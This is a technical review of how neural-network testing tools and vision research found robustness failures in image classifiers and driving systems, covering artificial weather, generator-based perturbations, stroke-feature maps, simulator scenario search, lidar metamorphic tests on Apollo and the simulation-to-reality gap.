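The testers mainly added the driving task and a tolerance for judging steering, which is a continuous output. The tolerances in DeepTest and DeepRoad do not show whether the car would have crashed. The testers' automatic oracle was less distinctive, because ImageNet-C also assumes that a dog in fog is still a dog and reuses the clean photograph's label, which is effectively a metamorphic relation.

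### Dates and citations

The dates below are those of the first public versions:

| Date | Work | Changes tested | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2016 | Dodge and Karam | Blur, noise, contrast, compression | Photograph classifiers |
| May 2017 | DeepXplore | Lighting, obstructions, dirt | Steering networks and several kinds of classifier |
| August 2017 | DeepTest | Fog, rain, brightness, contrast, blur, camera position | Steering networks |
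| December 2017 | VeriVis | Brightness, contrast, blur, fog, rotation and others | Classifiers, steering networks, commercial services |
| December 2017 | Engstrom and colleagues | Rotation, shift | Digit and photograph classifiers |
| February 2018 | DeepRoad | Snow, rain | Steering networks |
| July 2018 | ImageNet-C | Snow, frost, fog, brightness, noise, blur and others | Photograph classifiers |

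Among these works, testing researchers were the first to show failures under changed brightness, fog, rain and snow. DeepTest tested fog eleven months before ImageNet-C did. Vision researchers were the first to show failures under blur, noise and changed contrast, and Fawzi and Frossard had shown the effect of rotations two years before DeepTest. The idea that ordinary image degradation breaks neural networks was not new in 2017, but applying it to weather and steering was new.

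The two groups seem to have been largely unaware of each other's work. DeepTest, VeriVis and DeepRoad do not cite Dodge and Karam's study. Engstrom and colleagues do not cite any testing tool, and Hendrycks and Dietterich do not mention one in their review of related work. Hendrycks and Dietterich discuss a 2016 paper by Zheng and colleagues as a study of noisy images. DeepTest and VeriVis also cite that paper, but list it among defences against adversarial attacks.

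This separation helps explain why both sides misjudged what was new. Tian and colleagues compared their work with adversarial attacks, which made testing under realistic conditions seem a bigger advance than it was. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* describes recent work on testing neural networks as "generating artificial adversarial examples", which leaves out fog and rain.

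### Artificial and real weather

A failure under a fog filter matters for road safety only if real fog causes similar failures. DeepTest, DeepRoad and VeriVis did not test this. Zhang and colleagues judged the realism of their snow and rain images by eye, and Tian and colleagues acknowledge that their images may not match real conditions exactly, because those also depend on the position of the sun and the size of the raindrops.

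Artificial rain can look realistic and still be a poor test, because a network may react to details that people ignore. For DeepRoad, Zhang and colleagues removed the frames in which windscreen wipers crossed the view, so the generator never learned to draw them. In heavy rain, wipers would regularly cross the view of a camera behind a windscreen. Artificial rain can therefore miss real failures as well as cause false ones.

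If training a network on one type of blur does not help it with another, as the blur studies suggest, its response to Photoshop fog may not match its response to real fog. Tian and colleagues retrained Epoch on some of their foggy and rainy images and tested it on the rest. Its mean squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain. The training and test images came from the same filters, so the improvement shows only that Epoch had learned to handle those filters.

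To test artificial fog directly, researchers could record the same roads in clear weather and in real fog, add artificial fog to the clear recordings, and check whether the network fails in the same places in both kinds of fog. Until someone does this for a given filter and network, artificial weather is better for finding possible weaknesses than for estimating how often a car would fail.

### Newer models and the benchmark

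AlexNet dates from 2012, ResNet-50 from 2015 and the Udacity networks from about 2016, so their failure rates do not apply to models from 2025 and 2026. The benchmark results suggest that more accurate models make fewer errors on corrupted images, but the size of the improvement has to be measured for each model.

*Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes an objection that ImageNet-C and similar benchmarks underestimate robustness in many applications. These benchmarks treat each corruption as new to the network, even when it appears repeatedly. A car in fog receives thousands of foggy frames in a row, and a system that adapts to them could do better than its benchmark score suggests.

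Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to test networks on unfamiliar corruptions, so they discouraged training on the ones in their benchmark. A recent model trained on a vast range of web pictures has probably seen plenty of fog, snow and blur. A high score would still be good news for its users, but it would be weaker evidence that the model could handle a corruption it had never seen.

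## Did the tools find failures on unusual objects and scenes?

Fog and darkness change a whole picture fairly uniformly. Creating an unusual object or scene takes a different kind of change, such as putting a wolf on grass instead of snow. A tool cannot make that change while staying close to a seed in pixel values. Suppose moving a small object in a colour photograph changes a patch of 100 by 100 pixels by 0.3 in each of the three colour values. The L2 distance is √(30,000 × 0.3²), or about 52, while the usual limit for ImageNet is 3. Within that limit, a tool could change each value in the patch by only about four of its 256 levels.

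Removing the limit on the size of pixel changes does not help much, because almost all large changes produce noise rather than a realistic new scene, such as one with grass in place of snow. A hand-written filter for fog or brightness avoids the noise, but it applies the same effect to every picture, so it can't find the snow on the ground in a particular photograph and replace it with grass.

### Changing a picture from inside a generator

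Dunn and colleagues made such changes with BigGAN, a generator that turns random numbers and an ImageNet class label into a picture. Like DeepRoad's generator, it learned from a network that scores how real the pictures look. It has 18 layers, of which the early ones mostly determine objects and their arrangement, and the later ones determine edges, colours and textures.

The method works in four steps:

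1. The generator draws a seed of a chosen class, for example a palace. The class serves as the right answer.
2. The tool attaches an adjustable number, at first zero, to each output of the first six layers. Any change there carries through the remaining layers, so the picture changes as a whole.
3. The tool follows the gradient to adjust these numbers until the tested classifier gives a chosen wrong answer, for example "castle".
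4. It stops when the classifier's confidence in the wrong answer exceeds its confidence in every other class by a margin c.

Write f_y(x) for the classifier's confidence in class y, and t for the chosen wrong class. The tool lowers the following quantity until it is negative:

L = (highest f_y(x) among all classes except t) − f_t(x) + c

With a margin of 0.2, confidences of 0.8 in "palace" and 0.1 in "castle" give L = 0.9. If the confidences are 0.3 and 0.6 instead, L is −0.1, and the tool saves the picture.

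This is a gradient attack on the generator's activations instead of the pixels. It relies on a similar assumption, that small changes to the activations keep the seed's label correct. However, the pixel changes are much larger. In a check of 1,000 seeds, every altered picture exceeded the usual limits for both the L2 and L-infinity norms.

### Eight planted biases

To test whether the method could expose a known fault, Dunn and colleagues retrained classifiers on several hundred ImageNet pictures whose labels depended on an irrelevant feature. One classifier was trained on pictures of castles and palaces, labelled "palace" if the sky was clear and "castle" if it was cloudy. The researchers then confirmed on held-out pictures that each classifier had learned its bias.

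The researchers then generated 100 tests in each direction for each classifier and compared every test with its seed. A test exposed the bias if the feature had visibly changed as expected from the bias, for example if clouds had gathered over a palace that the classifier now called a castle.

| Planted rule | Tests exposing it, first class to second | Tests exposing it, second class to first |
|---|---|---|
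| Wolf on snow, husky on grass | 68% | 36% |
| Palace under clear sky, castle under cloud | 67% | 73% |
| Screen if switched on, monitor if off | 48% | 32% |
| Screwdriver if sloping down, ballpoint pen if sloping up | 21% | 9% |
| Coffee mug if handle on right, cup if on left | 15% | 16% |
| Alp if strongly coloured, volcano if not | 94% | 88% |
| German shepherd if tongue in, golden retriever if tongue out | 25% | 34% |
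| Orange with leaves, lemon without | 69% | 11% |

The average is 44%. Some low figures may be due to the generator. Dunn and colleagues suggest that it rarely produces lemons surrounded by leaves, which would explain why the fruit rule appeared much less often in one direction.

Their argument that existing methods would score 0% on all eight rules is convincing for skies, snow and tongues, but not for the mug. A flipped photograph of a mug still shows a mug, with its handle on the other side, so flipping the test pictures should easily expose that rule. Flipping also turns a downward slope into an upward one, and a colour filter would test the rule for alps and volcanoes. Testers already used flips and colour changes, as Pavlitskaya and colleagues did for person detection. The generator did worst, on average, on the two rules that a flip would expose. Its real advantage is that the tester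 does not have to think of each change beforehand.

The percentages also lack a baseline. The researchers knew which feature to look for, and they did not count how often it changed in tests of a classifier without the bias. Chance is very unlikely to explain the 94% for colour, but it could explain the 15% for the mug handle.

### Failures without a simple description

Dunn and colleagues also tested EfficientNet-B4, then among the most accurate ImageNet classifiers, without planting a bias in it. They generated at least 200 failures for each of the same pairs of classes. This time the failures did not follow any simple rule such as "cloudy means castle".

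They attribute this to training, which rewards any pattern that separates the classes, whether or not people have a name for it. To tell lions from sunflowers, a network may do better by relying on fur texture than by learning what a leg is, since the legs may be out of view.

A failure that nobody can describe is hard to act on. By contrast, if a model mislabels palaces as castles when the sky is cloudy, a developer can collect more photographs of palaces on cloudy days. Some of the class pairs also make poor tests, because a switch between their labels is not clearly an error. Many people would call the same object a screen or a monitor, and a coffee mug is a cup.

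### The transfer test

Failures without a description could simply be adversarial examples in another form. Dunn and colleagues checked this with two ResNet-50 classifiers that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples so that a network resists them. If pixel changes and feature changes exploited the same weakness, these classifiers should cope about equally well with both. Their accuracy was as follows:

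| Tests generated for | Tested classifier | Pixel changes | Feature changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4 | Trained against L2 attacks | 56% | 27% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | Trained against L-infinity attacks | 53% | 24% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | Trained against L2 attacks | 36% | 25% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | Trained against L-infinity attacks | 32% | 22% |

Dunn and colleagues conclude that their method detects a different kind of fault. The 29-point gap in the first two rows supports this, but the gap in the other two is only 10 or 11 points.

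Changed labels may account for part of the gap. In the earlier experiments, about one test in five no longer matched its seed's label. If all the correct answers came from the other 80% of tests, the scores of 27% and 24% would rise to 34% and 30%, still far below 56% and 53%. But for the tests made on ResNet-50, the same correction gives about 31% and 28%, which leaves a gap of only about five points.

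The seeds are another source of error. Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, had people judge unaltered BigGAN pictures. A majority of the five judges rejected about 53 of every 192 pictures for not showing the intended class. The 2021 study describes no such screening. If its seeds were equally faulty, and the pixel tests started from real photographs, both corrections together would raise 27% and 24% to about 47% and 41%. The 2021 study does not report the classifiers' scores on the unaltered seeds, which would help settle the matter.

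The comparison also lacks an ordinary classifier of a third design. The two adversarially trained classifiers appear to be the same ones that scored 57.90% and 55.45% on normal ImageNet photographs in the 2020 study. If so, the pixel changes made for EfficientNet-B4 hardly affected them. Adversarial training may be the reason, but pixel changes tuned to EfficientNet-B4 may also have little effect on any other network.

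The 2020 experiments provide better evidence that the faults differ. There Dunn and colleagues measured how large a change to the generator's activations had to be before a classifier gave a chosen wrong answer. They had removed the faulty seeds first. These are the average sizes:

| Classifier | Changes to the first six layers | Changes to the last six layers |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 89 | 7.4 |
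| ResNet-50, trained against L2 attacks | 33 | 141 |
| ResNet-50, trained against L-infinity attacks | 29 | 102 |

Changes to the last layers affect fine detail, and adversarial training made the classifiers at least 13 times as resistant to them. Changes to the first layers affect shapes and objects, and the adversarially trained classifiers failed when these changes were about a third as large as those needed to make the other classifiers fail. If both kinds of change exploited a single weakness, training should have shifted resistance to both in the same direction. In the same experiment on MNIST, adversarial training did not affect resistance to coarse changes, perhaps because small digits have so few coarse features.

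For photograph classifiers, this method found something beyond the usual adversarial examples. It is less certain that real photographs would cause the same failures. Clouds over a palace are common, but the search picks whichever combination of shapes, colours and background fools the classifier, and that exact combination may never occur.

### Editing the strokes of a digit

Another group of tools replaces the neural generator with a description of the input that people can edit. DeepJanus represents a handwritten digit as a set of curves and looks for pairs of similar digits that the network treats differently. *DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) used the same representation to find which kinds of handwriting cause failures.

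Their tool, also called DeepHyperion, fills in a map. One axis might be the boldness of the strokes and the other their slant, so each cell stands for one style of writing. The tool repeatedly picks a digit from the map, shifts its curves slightly and works out which cell the new digit belongs to. Each cell keeps only the digit with the lowest score:

score = (confidence in the correct digit) − (highest confidence in any other digit)

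If the network assigns an image of a 5 a confidence of 0.55 for 5 and 0.40 for 3, the image scores the difference, 0.15. If a new image of a 5 in the same cell gets 0.30 for 5 and 0.65 for 3, it scores −0.35. The negative score means the network misclassified the new image, which replaces the earlier one.

The axes need features that people recognise and a program can measure. Three of the researchers rated 630 MNIST digits and compared their ratings with various formulas. Boldness ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with the number of bright pixels, discontinuity ratings had one of 0.90 with the total length of the gaps, and slant ratings had one of 0.43 with the slope of a fitted line. The best formula for smoothness had a correlation of only 0.05, so they left that feature out.

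In one-hour runs that started from images of the digit 5, DeepHyperion found the following average numbers of failures:

| Tool and features | Failures per run |
|---|---|
| DeepHyperion, slant and boldness | 7,292 |
| DeepHyperion, discontinuity and boldness | 2,658 |
| DeepHyperion, slant and discontinuity | 1,163 |
| DLFuzz | 111 |
| DeepJanus | 43 |

These totals exaggerate the difference, because DeepHyperion keeps altering digits that already fail, collecting many near-copies. The number of map cells with at least one failure is more informative. DeepHyperion found failures in more than 100 cells for each pair of features, on maps with up to 625 cells, and in more cells than the other two tools did. This comparison is still biased towards DeepHyperion, because the maps use the features it was designed to explore.

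People do write bold, slanted 5s, so these failures can happen without an attacker. The map also gives developers a description of the failures, which they lacked for EfficientNet-B4. The label is again the weak point, because Zohdinasab and colleagues' tool checked that the curves stayed inside the picture but not that they still formed a 5, so a well-formed 6 would count as a failure.

The approach also works only if someone can write an editable description. This is possible for a digit or for the course of a road in a driving simulator, but Riccio and Tonella found that it is not possible for complex photographs. These tools are therefore of little use for finding failures on unusual objects.

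### Feature-aware generators of 2026

In *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026) used a tool called Detect to change photographs in ways that can be described in words. Detect uses StyleGAN, an image generator whose pictures depend on internal values called channels, 9,088 in this case. Many of these channels each control one visible feature, such as the eyebrows or the lighting.

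Detect uses gradients to find the channels that most affect the tested classifier, then changes them one at a time. If a change lowers the classifier's score for its answer by more than 40%, the channel counts as influential. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, then compares the images before and after the change. For a classifier that detects eyeglasses, adding or removing glasses is relevant to the task, but raising an eyebrow is not. An influential channel that is irrelevant to the task suggests that the classifier relies on a feature it should ignore.

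The researchers compared two eyeglasses classifiers with almost the same accuracy. One was a ResNet-50, fully retrained for the task, and the other a vision transformer called SWAG, in which only the final layers were new:

| | ResNet-50 | SWAG |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 99.70% | 99.17% |
| Relevant influential channels | 68 | 39 |
| Irrelevant influential channels | 36 | 56 |
| Relevant share | 0.65 | 0.41 |

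Eyebrow height, clothing and frame style influenced ResNet-50. SWAG was more sensitive to face width and light strength. Ordinary accuracy did not reveal this difference, which is a good argument for testing features separately.

The numbers do not count errors, because a channel is influential if it lowers the score enough, even when the final answer stays correct. StyleGAN also does not separate features perfectly, so changing the eyebrows may slightly alter the glasses. Chen and colleagues suggest that SWAG did worse because most of its layers kept their original weights, but the experiment used only one network of each type, so it cannot separate that explanation from the difference in design.

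A simplified version of Detect was also compared with Mimicry, a 2025 tool that blends the internal values of pictures from different classes. On the eyeglasses task, Detect took about 1.3 seconds per test, compared with 97 for Mimicry, and changed the pictures only about a third as much. For cars, Mimicry got closer to the point where the detector's answer changes. Detect's smaller changes make failures easier to explain, but some systems may need broader changes before they fail.

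Retraining on Detect's pictures raised ResNet-50's accuracy on held-out generated tests from 93.5% to 100%, while its accuracy on real photographs stayed at 99.7%. The retraining pictures and the held-out tests came from the same generator, so the gain may not carry over to unusual real faces.

Merabishvili and colleagues tried to help Mimicry find more valid failures by setting ψ, which controls the pull towards the average picture, separately for each seed. On MNIST, this gave 15 valid failures from 161 seeds, compared with 11 from 504 without the pull. On CIFAR-10 it made almost no difference, giving 13 valid failures from 255 seeds, compared with 13 from 275.

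Pulling pictures towards the average works against a search for rare scenes. Generators are also limited more broadly because they learn from existing pictures and, as Dunn and colleagues acknowledge, may miss some of the variety even in those. A generator trained on hardly any pictures of white trailers against bright skies is unlikely to produce one. These tools can vary familiar objects in many ways, but they are poorly suited to finding objects and situations missing from the data.

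### Poses, backgrounds and real photographs

Vision researchers usually got unusual scenes more directly, by arranging, rendering or photographing them. The wolf on snow was already a well-known example when Dunn and colleagues used it. In *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a classifier on wolves photographed in snow and huskies photographed without it, then showed that an explanation of the classifier's answers could reveal its reliance on the snow. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) pasted objects into photographs where they did not belong. Object detectors missed some of the pasted objects and changed their answers about other things in the scene.

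*Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested a classifier on rendered pictures of familiar objects, such as a school bus, made by rotating and moving three-dimensional models. The classifier was wrong for 97% of the poses, although people easily recognised the objects in their usual positions. Many of the poses are rare in daily life, so 97% is not an error rate for ordinary photographs. But a self-driving car would still need to recognise a bus lying on its side after a crash.

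ObjectNet (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) tested the same weakness with real objects. People photographed household items at home, following instructions about the background, rotation and viewpoint. The researchers reported that performance was 40–45% lower than on other benchmarks. This avoids the oracle problem, because the photographer knows what the object is before taking the picture. It also shows that the failures can occur without an attacker.

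*Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) collected unaltered photographs and kept those that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Similar classifiers then got very few of them right. The photographs show that such failures exist, but the scores can't be used to estimate how common they are, because the photographs were chosen for having fooled a classifier.

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) introduced AdaVision, a tool that helps users find groups of pictures that a classifier gets wrong. A user describes a group in words, and the tool retrieves matching photographs from a huge web collection. The user marks the classifier's mistakes, and the tool searches for more pictures like them. A language model generates ideas for further groups to try. The groups that users found had failure rates two to three times as high as those found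 by automatic clustering of errors. Each group also has a description from the start, unlike the failures of EfficientNet-B4.

By date, vision researchers were clearly first to show most of these failures:

| Kind of failure | Vision and machine-learning research | Testing tools |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on the background | 2016, planted bias | 2021, planted biases (Dunn and colleagues) |
| Objects in unusual places | 2018, pasted objects | No separate demonstration among the tools above |
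| Unusual poses and viewpoints | 2018, rendered objects; 2019, ObjectNet | No separate demonstration among the tools above |
| Failures mapped by stroke features | No equivalent among the studies above | 2021, DeepHyperion |

Searching a generator for failures did not begin with software testing either. Dunn and colleagues cite Zhao, Dua and Singh, who searched the input of a generative network for adversarial examples in October 2017. Dunn and colleagues added changes to the generator's inner layers, which allow a wider range of alterations. They presented this work in 2020 as a study of robustness and in 2021 at a software-testing conference, so assigning it to one field is somewhat arbitrary.

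Later classifiers do much better on the two photograph collections. Radford, Kim and colleagues (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021) compared CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned web pictures, with a ResNet-101 that was equally accurate on ImageNet. CLIP scored 72% on ObjectNet and 77% on the natural adversarial examples, while the ResNet scored 33% and 3%. The high failure rates of 2018 and 2019 therefore depended heavily on the classifiers' training data.

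## Did the tools find dangerous situations in driving systems?

A wrong steering angle on one frame of video may be harmless, but small errors over many frames can take a car out of its lane. A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) with its heading off by 1° drifts sideways by about 35 cm every second. If the network corrects the heading on the next frame, a twentieth of a second later, the car has drifted less than 2 cm. If the error lasts three seconds, the car has drifted about a metre, and a car 1.8 metres wide that started in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane, with 85 cm to spare on each side, has crossed the lane line.

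DeepXplore, DeepTest and DeepRoad all judged steering one image at a time, so their failure counts do not show what the car would have done next. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) cites two studies that found a network's mean squared error is a poor guide to how well it drives, because testers can't trace how small errors on single images lead to an accident.

### Recorded images and a moving car

Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, measured this gap. They used Autumn and Chauffeur, two steering networks that DeepRoad had also tested, and PreScan, a commercial driving simulator. They generated 50 random scenarios with varied roads, traffic and weather, and tested each network on every scenario in two ways:

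- In offline testing, the network received a sequence of images that the simulator had already recorded, and its answers had no effect on the car. The result was acceptable if the average error was below 2.5°.
- In online testing, the network steered the simulated car, so each answer changed the next image. The result was acceptable if the car stayed within about a metre of the centre of its lane.

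| Offline result | Online result | Autumn | Chauffeur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Acceptable | 4 | 9 |
| Acceptable | Unacceptable | 22 | 17 |
| Unacceptable | Unacceptable | 24 | 24 |
| Unacceptable | Acceptable | 0 | 0 |

The two methods disagreed in 44% of the scenarios for Autumn and 34% for Chauffeur, and each time offline testing made the system look safer. In one scenario, the error stayed below 1° on every image, but the car drifted more than 1.5 metres from the centre of the lane. Ul Haq and colleagues explain that small errors add up when the car moves. The training data may make this worse. Recordings of human drivers mostly show the road from the middle of the lane, so once the car starts to drift, the network soon receives views that were rare in its training.

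The zeros in the last row suggest that a large offline error is a reliable sign of danger. The evidence is weaker for Autumn, which drove safely in only four scenarios. If offline error and safe driving were unrelated, all four would still have had an acceptable offline result about 6% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for Chauffeur's nine safe drives.

This does not confirm the failures that DeepTest reported, because Ul Haq and colleagues averaged the error over a whole sequence, while DeepTest counted failures in single images. Fog usually lasts for many frames, so a network that steers badly in one foggy frame will probably steer badly in the next. A pixel pattern that DeepXplore fitted to one image may stop working as soon as the car moves. Failures in bad weather or changed light are therefore more likely to matter on the road than failures that depend on an exact pattern.

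The simulator may have caused some of the online failures. Before the main experiment, Ul Haq and colleagues matched 92 simulated drives with stretches of real video that required similar steering. Autumn's average error differed by about 0.7° between the real and simulated images, and Chauffeur's by about 2°. For Chauffeur, the difference exceeded 2.5° in nearly a third of the pairs, and the simulated images always gave the larger error. Ul Haq and colleagues concluded that simulated images were a reliable substitute for real ones. That conclusion seems fair for Autumn but too strong for Chauffeur, since some of its 41 online failures could be due to unfamiliar graphics.

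An extended study, *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021), again found that offline testing missed many of the safety violations that online testing detected. This supports the earlier result, but both studies come from the same group and concern steering networks.

### Searching for dangerous traffic situations

Random scenarios can expose a weak steering network, but they may rarely lead to a near-collision. In *Testing Vision-Based Control Systems Using Learnable Evolutionary Algorithms*, Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues (2018) therefore searched for dangerous scenarios with an evolutionary algorithm, a method inspired by natural selection. An earlier study from the same group, which *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, 2020) describes in detail, also used evolutionary search.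 It tested PeVi, a system that warns the driver when a pedestrian is in or near an area in front of the car. In the test scenario, a pedestrian crosses a straight city street from the right.

The search works as follows:

1. Five numbers describe each scenario: the car's speed (up to 25 metres per second), the pedestrian's speed (up to 5 metres per second), two coordinates for the pedestrian's starting position, and the direction in which the pedestrian walks.
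2. The tool runs a group of ten scenarios in the simulator.
3. It scores each one by three measures of danger: the smallest distance between car and pedestrian, the smallest distance between pedestrian and warning area, and the shortest time to collision. Lower values mean more danger.
4. It compares scenarios in pairs and selects the more dangerous ones as parents.
5. It mixes the numbers of two parents to make new scenarios, and shifts some of the numbers at random.
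6. It repeats the process until 150 minutes have passed.

Time to collision is the time until impact if the car and the pedestrian keep their current speed and direction. A car moving at 15 metres per second towards a person standing 30 metres ahead has a time to collision of two seconds.

With three measures, it is not always clear which scenario is more dangerous. Suppose the tool has run three scenarios:

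| Scenario | Distance to car | Distance to warning area | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 m | 0 m | 1.2 s |
| B | 4 m | 1 m | 1.5 s |
| C | 5 m | 0.5 m | 0.8 s |

Scenario A is more dangerous than B on every measure, so the search ranks A higher. Neither A nor C is more dangerous than the other on every measure, so the search ranks them equally at first. This keeps scenarios with different kinds of danger in the group.

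The simulator largely removes the oracle problem, because it records exactly where the car and the pedestrian are, so nobody has to label images. But a collision does not prove that PeVi failed, because PeVi only warns and the driver has to brake. Borg and colleagues therefore call a scenario critical if it ends in a collision or a near miss, meaning a distance of at most 1 metre or a time to collision of at most 0.5 seconds. They count it as a safety violation only if PeVi also failed to detect the pedestrian.

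In the earlier study, the evolutionary search did better than random search given the same 150 minutes, which shows that guidance can help when it uses a measure directly related to the danger. DeepTest made no such comparison for neuron coverage.

The 2018 method by Ben Abdessalem and colleagues adds machine learning to the usual mixing and random changes, to steer the search towards critical scenarios. According to slides by Briand (2018), one of its developers, the group tested an automatic emergency braking system in scenes that could include parked cars and trees. After a round of search, a classification model learns which combinations of settings contain most of the critical scenarios. The next round searches within those combinations, and its results improve the model.

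They report that the model accurately identified the conditions likely to lead to failure. For example, a rule might be that the system often fails when the car is moving fast and the pedestrian steps out from behind a parked car. An engineer can use such a rule to decide which conditions to work on.

These failures can happen without an attacker, since pedestrians do step in front of cars. But the search moves towards extreme scenarios. The ranges for PeVi allow a pedestrian to run at 18 km/h in front of a car travelling at 90 km/h on a city street. The number of dangerous scenarios a search finds therefore does not show how often they would happen in traffic.

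### The same tests in another simulator

Some failures may come from the simulator instead of the driving system. To check this, Borg and colleagues moved PeVi and the search from PreScan to Pro-SiVIC, another commercial simulator. They limited the scene to little more than the road, the car and the pedestrian, so that differences in scenery would not affect the comparison.

The search found critical scenarios in both simulators. However, when Borg and colleagues ran the same scenarios in both, the safety violations and the movements of the car and the pedestrian differed notably. PeVi was likely to miss pedestrians when the car went faster than 72 km/h, which was the only finding about it that held in both simulators. That is a useful warning, though most city streets have a much lower speed limit.

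Borg and colleagues point out that a simulated failure can come from an error in the simulator or in its models of cameras and other sensors. PeVi also failed to receive about 20% of the messages from Pro-SiVIC. The researchers ran each scenario 20 times and used the most frequent result, and found that the lost messages then had no effect. They recommend using more than one simulator. This can reveal results that depend on a single simulator, but two simulators may share an unrealistic assumption.

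### Random points in Apollo's laser data

In a 2019 study, Zhou and Sun tested Apollo, the software that the Chinese company Baidu uses in its self-driving vehicles. One of Apollo's sensors is a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of more than 100,000 points per frame. Apollo uses a detailed map to keep only the points in the region of interest, meaning the roads and junctions where the car can drive. A neural network then groups these points into obstacles, and another step draws a box around each one.

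The test used a metamorphic relation. Extra points outside the region of interest should not make an obstacle inside it disappear, just as an insect far from the road should not hide a pedestrian in front of the car. Zhou and Sun took 1,000 recorded frames for each experiment, scattered random points outside the region, and compared the number of obstacles before and after:

| Random points added | Frames with fewer obstacles afterwards |
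|---|---|
| 10 | 27 (2.7%) |
| 100 | 121 (12.1%) |
| 1,000 | 335 (33.5%) |

Even 1,000 points are less than 1% of a frame. In one example, that many points removed three cars from the results. In another, ten points were enough to remove a pedestrian.

Comparing obstacle counts is only a rough check. It misses a frame in which a real obstacle disappears and a false one appears. It can also report a problem when the software merges two neighbouring cars into one box or stops reporting a false obstacle. The share of frames in which a real obstacle vanished could therefore be higher or lower than the share in the table.

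Zhou and Sun reported the problem to Baidu on 10 March 2018. The Apollo team replied on 19 March, one day after an Uber test car running different software killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The team confirmed the error, writing "It might happen", and suggested improving the network by training it on altered data. This answer is incomplete because the map filter should have removed the added points before they reached the network. More training might hide the problem without explaining how those points affected the result.

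The test also shares DeepTest's limitation of judging each frame separately, so Ul Haq and colleagues class it as offline. Apollo normally tracks obstacles from one frame to the next, but Zhou and Sun did not include the tracker. The sensor records about ten frames a second, so the tracker might easily compensate for an obstacle missed in one frame. Missing a pedestrian for a whole second would be much more dangerous, but the results do not show how long obstacles would stay missing.

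These failures are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, because Zhou and Sun did not use gradients or a search to find points that would fool the network. A single random arrangement of 1,000 points was enough to cause a failure in a third of the frames. As in an attack, the changes were small and should not have mattered, but the failures are closer to those caused by sensor noise and could happen without an attacker.

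The added points only roughly imitate real noise. Rain and dust would form clouds and block some of the laser pulses that now reach obstacles, so the 33.5% figure is not a failure rate for rain or dust. An attacker might also exploit the same weakness. SoS-VO's *Autonomous Vehicles Can Be Fooled to 'See' Nonexistent Obstacles*, a summary on a security-research website, describes a real attack on Apollo in which University of Michigan researchers sent false laser signals to make it detect a nonexistent obstacle.

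Zhang, Towey and colleagues (2023) later applied the same approach to Apollo's cameras in *Metamorphic Testing Harness for the Baidu Apollo Perception-Camera Module*. They changed the brightness of parts of driving scenes and found that Apollo detected obstacles inconsistently.

### Methods that do not look inside the network

Most of this work uses neither neuron coverage nor disagreement between models on the same input. Ul Haq and colleagues generated scenarios at random, the PeVi study searched by distance and time, and Zhou and Sun added random points.

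Earlier studies of driving tests show a similar division. Ul Haq and colleagues list eleven. Eight of these, including the studies that introduced DeepXplore, DeepTest and DeepRoad, tested networks offline. The other three tested complete driving systems in simulation. One generated virtual roads until the car left its lane, another tried combinations of scenario settings, and the third provided a language for describing scenarios. These researchers use "coverage" to mean coverage of traffic situations, not neurons.

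The driving results are therefore good evidence for software testing in general. Testers wrote down a requirement, such as "detect the pedestrian", varied the conditions and found violations. But the results give little support to the tools that Li and colleagues criticised, because the criticism concerned the use of neuron coverage. Zhou and Sun used the same kind of metamorphic relation as DeepTest on a working system, which gives some support to that part of DeepTest but not to its use of neuron coverage.

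### From simulation to a physical car

A driving system may fail in simulation but not on a real road, or the reverse. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) tested for both by running a small physical car and a simulated copy of it on the same courses.

They used two driving systems. One was a network with the DAVE-2 design, trained to steer on about 180,000 real camera images. The other was modular, with separate steps for finding obstacles, planning a path and following it. It found obstacles without a neural network, by grouping nearby lidar points.

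The researchers also tried two mixtures of simulation and reality. In the first, the real car moved around the room but its driving system received simulated images or lidar data. In the second, the system received data from the real sensors with virtual objects added. The courses were an easy one, a harder one with obstacles on and just after a bend, and one in an unfamiliar room. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane:

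| Course and system | Simulation only | Real car, simulated sensors | Real car, virtual objects added | Fully real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, network | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Easy, modular | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Harder, network | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Harder, modular | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| New room, network | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
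| New room, modular | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The simulation showed false failures and missed real ones. On the harder course, the network failed five times in simulation, but those failures did not happen in reality. In the new room, it never failed in simulation, although the real car left its lane every time. A tester who relied on the simulation would have missed this fault and tried to fix one that did not affect the real car.

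The simulated images probably caused the false alarms, as they may have for Chauffeur. In the mixed tests, the network still failed when the real car moved but the images were simulated, and it succeeded when the images came from the real camera. The researchers suggest that in the new room, the simulation did not reproduce the unfamiliar surroundings that confused the network.

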